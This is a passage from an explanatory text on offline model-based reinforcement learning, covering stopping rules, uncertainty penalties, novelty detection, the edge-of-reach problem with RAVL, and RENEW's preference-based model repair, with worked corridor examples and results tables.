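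*MOReL* (2020) uses a stopping rule instead. It divides state-action pairs into known and unknown, and an agent that enters an unknown pair in the model moves to a permanent HALT state with a large negative reward. According to *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), in the practical version a pair is unknown if the predictions of any two models in an ensemble differ by more than a threshold. In the corridor, three models predict that an untried step left leads to cells 36, 41 and 43. The largest difference is 7, so a threshold of 1 would stop the agent there. Yu and colleagues point out that a penalty can let an agent pass briefly through uncertain states to reach familiar ones, which a stopping rule forbids.

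Newer methods keep the same two ideas. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines the penalty with PPO, a widely used training algorithm, to train policies for real robots from recorded data. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout at an unknown pair and sets the reward from then on to zero instead of a large negative value. This deters the agent if it could have earned more by continuing, but if every step has a negative reward, the agent could do better by ending the rollout early.

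### A novelty detector for planners

A planner can use a similar penalty when it chooses its actions. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, add one to DINO-WM, the world model that predicts the features of a fixed image network. They train a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct the features of the training images. It reconstructs unfamiliar features poorly, so the reconstruction error serves as a sign of novelty. The planner then looks for the action sequence with the lowest total cost:

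$$L=L_{\text{goal}}+w\sum_i L_{\text{novelty}}(\hat z_i)$$

$L_{\text{goal}}$ is the distance between the last predicted state and the goal, and $\hat z_i$ is the state predicted after the $i$th action.

In three simulated tasks, a robot arm had to move loose particles, a rope or a cloth into a target arrangement. The world model was trained on a small dataset of random actions, so the shift here is from random to purposeful behaviour. The table gives the average final distance from the target, so lower is better.

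| Task | No novelty cost | Weight 0.125 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | 0.362 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | 1.014 | 1.146 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | 5.372 | 6.109 |

The best weight reduced the distance by 7% for particles, 27% for rope and 42% for cloth. But each figure averages only five scenes, and the best weight differed between tasks. A high weight may make the planner put staying in familiar states ahead of reaching the goal. Jing and Boularias also acknowledge that the method is biased against states the model has not seen, including useful ones.

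The detector has another weakness because it examines only the predicted state. A corridor model that predicts a step right for every action would put the agent in cell 41 after a step left from cell 40. Cell 41 is familiar, so the detector would not flag the error. MOReL's rule also uses the action, so it could catch this error if its ensemble's predictions differed.

### Failure with a perfect model

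*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports that offline methods with uncertainty penalties often collapse in score when the true simulator replaces the learned model. The true simulator has no model uncertainty, so the penalties vanish and the methods become identical. If model error were the reason these methods need penalties, they should have scored best with a perfect model.

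The cause lies in how these methods combine short rollouts with a value function. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ moves towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a)\;\leftarrow\;r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

Suppose the dataset contains only cells 50 to 100 of the corridor, and rollouts last 10 steps. An agent that starts in cell 50 and always walks left reaches cell 40 on its last step. No rollout can reach cell 40 earlier, so the agent never tries an action there, and no update ever corrects its value. But updates for cell 41 use that value. True values in the corridor never exceed 1, so if the network happens to give cell 40 a value of 3, walking left looks better than collecting the reward at the other end. The error then spreads from cell to cell. Because the same network supplies all the values, raising the values of nearby cells can raise cell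 40's value again.

Sims and colleagues call such places edge-of-reach states. Their solution, RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning), trains several value functions and uses their lowest estimate in each update. The estimates differ most in states that no update has covered, so these states get low values. The table compares RAVL with MOBILE, one of the strongest penalty methods, on data from partly trained policies.

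| Robot | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| One-legged hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Two-legged walker | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. When values exploded during training with a learned model, the model's predicted rewards stayed below 10, but explaining those values would have required rewards of around 100 million. In a small test environment with perfect dynamics, correcting the values of 0.4% of states restored learning. Sims and colleagues also found that the usual uncertainty penalties tend to be high where RAVL's value functions disagree. The penalties may therefore have worked largely by keeping agents away from edge-of-reach states, which also tend to lie far from the data.

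So a penalty's success on these benchmarks is weak evidence that it prevents model exploitation, but this doesn't mean exploitation is rare. Sims and colleagues note that learned models for these benchmarks are already very accurate, and they treat model error as a separate problem that may need its own penalty elsewhere. The controller in Take Cover, for example, exploited real faults in its model, and it had no value function that could be wrong. The cheetah's scores hardly changed, so how severe the problem is depends on the task. RAVL doesn't make the model more accurate.

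### Repairing a model with preferences

Penalties and stopping rules make an agent avoid places where the model may be wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) instead tries to repair the model there, without new rollouts. It relies on the idea that a person who couldn't demonstrate a task can often still recognize an impossible imagined result, such as an agent passing through a wall.

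The method works in rounds:

1. Find recorded states where an ensemble of models disagrees, and choose actions at random there.
2. Generate pairs of possible transitions with the model.
3. Ask which transition in each pair is more realistic.
4. Train the model to give the preferred transition a higher probability, then measure the disagreement again.

If $\ell(\sigma)$ is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a transition $\sigma$, the model's predicted chance that a person prefers $\sigma^0$ to $\sigma^1$ is

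$$P(\sigma^0\succ\sigma^1)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell(\sigma^0)-\ell(\sigma^1))}}$$

Suppose a corridor model predicts that a step left from cell 40 has a 60% chance of leading to cell 41 and a 20% chance of leading to cell 39. The formula predicts that a person comparing the two will call cell 39 more realistic only a quarter of the time. If the person chooses cell 39, training raises its probability relative to that of cell 41. The person has to be asked which result is more realistic, because someone asked which is better for the task might prefer the shortcut through the wall.

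In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, a model trained on a small dataset predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly. After 1,600 answers to RENEW's questions, its accuracy rose to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions came from states chosen uniformly. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, RENEW's questions improved the model, while questions from uniformly chosen states made it worse. The gap did narrow, and since the questions concern random actions, the narrowing probably extends to a random agent's data.

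However, the answers came from a program that knew the true rules, and real people would make mistakes. Models trained from scratch also needed about a million uniformly chosen comparisons to become roughly as accurate as models trained on 1,000 real transitions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested only small puzzles and simple control tasks. RENEW goes beyond the data already collected, because every answer adds information about the environment.

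### The limit of reweighting

Without new information of that kind, reweighting the data can't fill a gap in coverage, because missing records add nothing to the loss. Risk extrapolation has the same limit. If no demonstrator stepped left in cell 80, combining their data won't supply that step.

Reweighting doesn't help with the cart's noiseless controller either, because every model that fits the controller's data perfectly will fit it perfectly under any weights. If all the models in an ensemble have learned the same wrong effect of a push, a penalty based on their disagreement is close to zero where the agent needs it.

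Any correct prediction about an untried action therefore comes from an assumption about how the environment generalizes. The mirrored action input in the corridor was one such assumption. It led to correct predictions for 99 of the 100 missing transitions, but the task agent's data could not have revealed the mistake about the wall.
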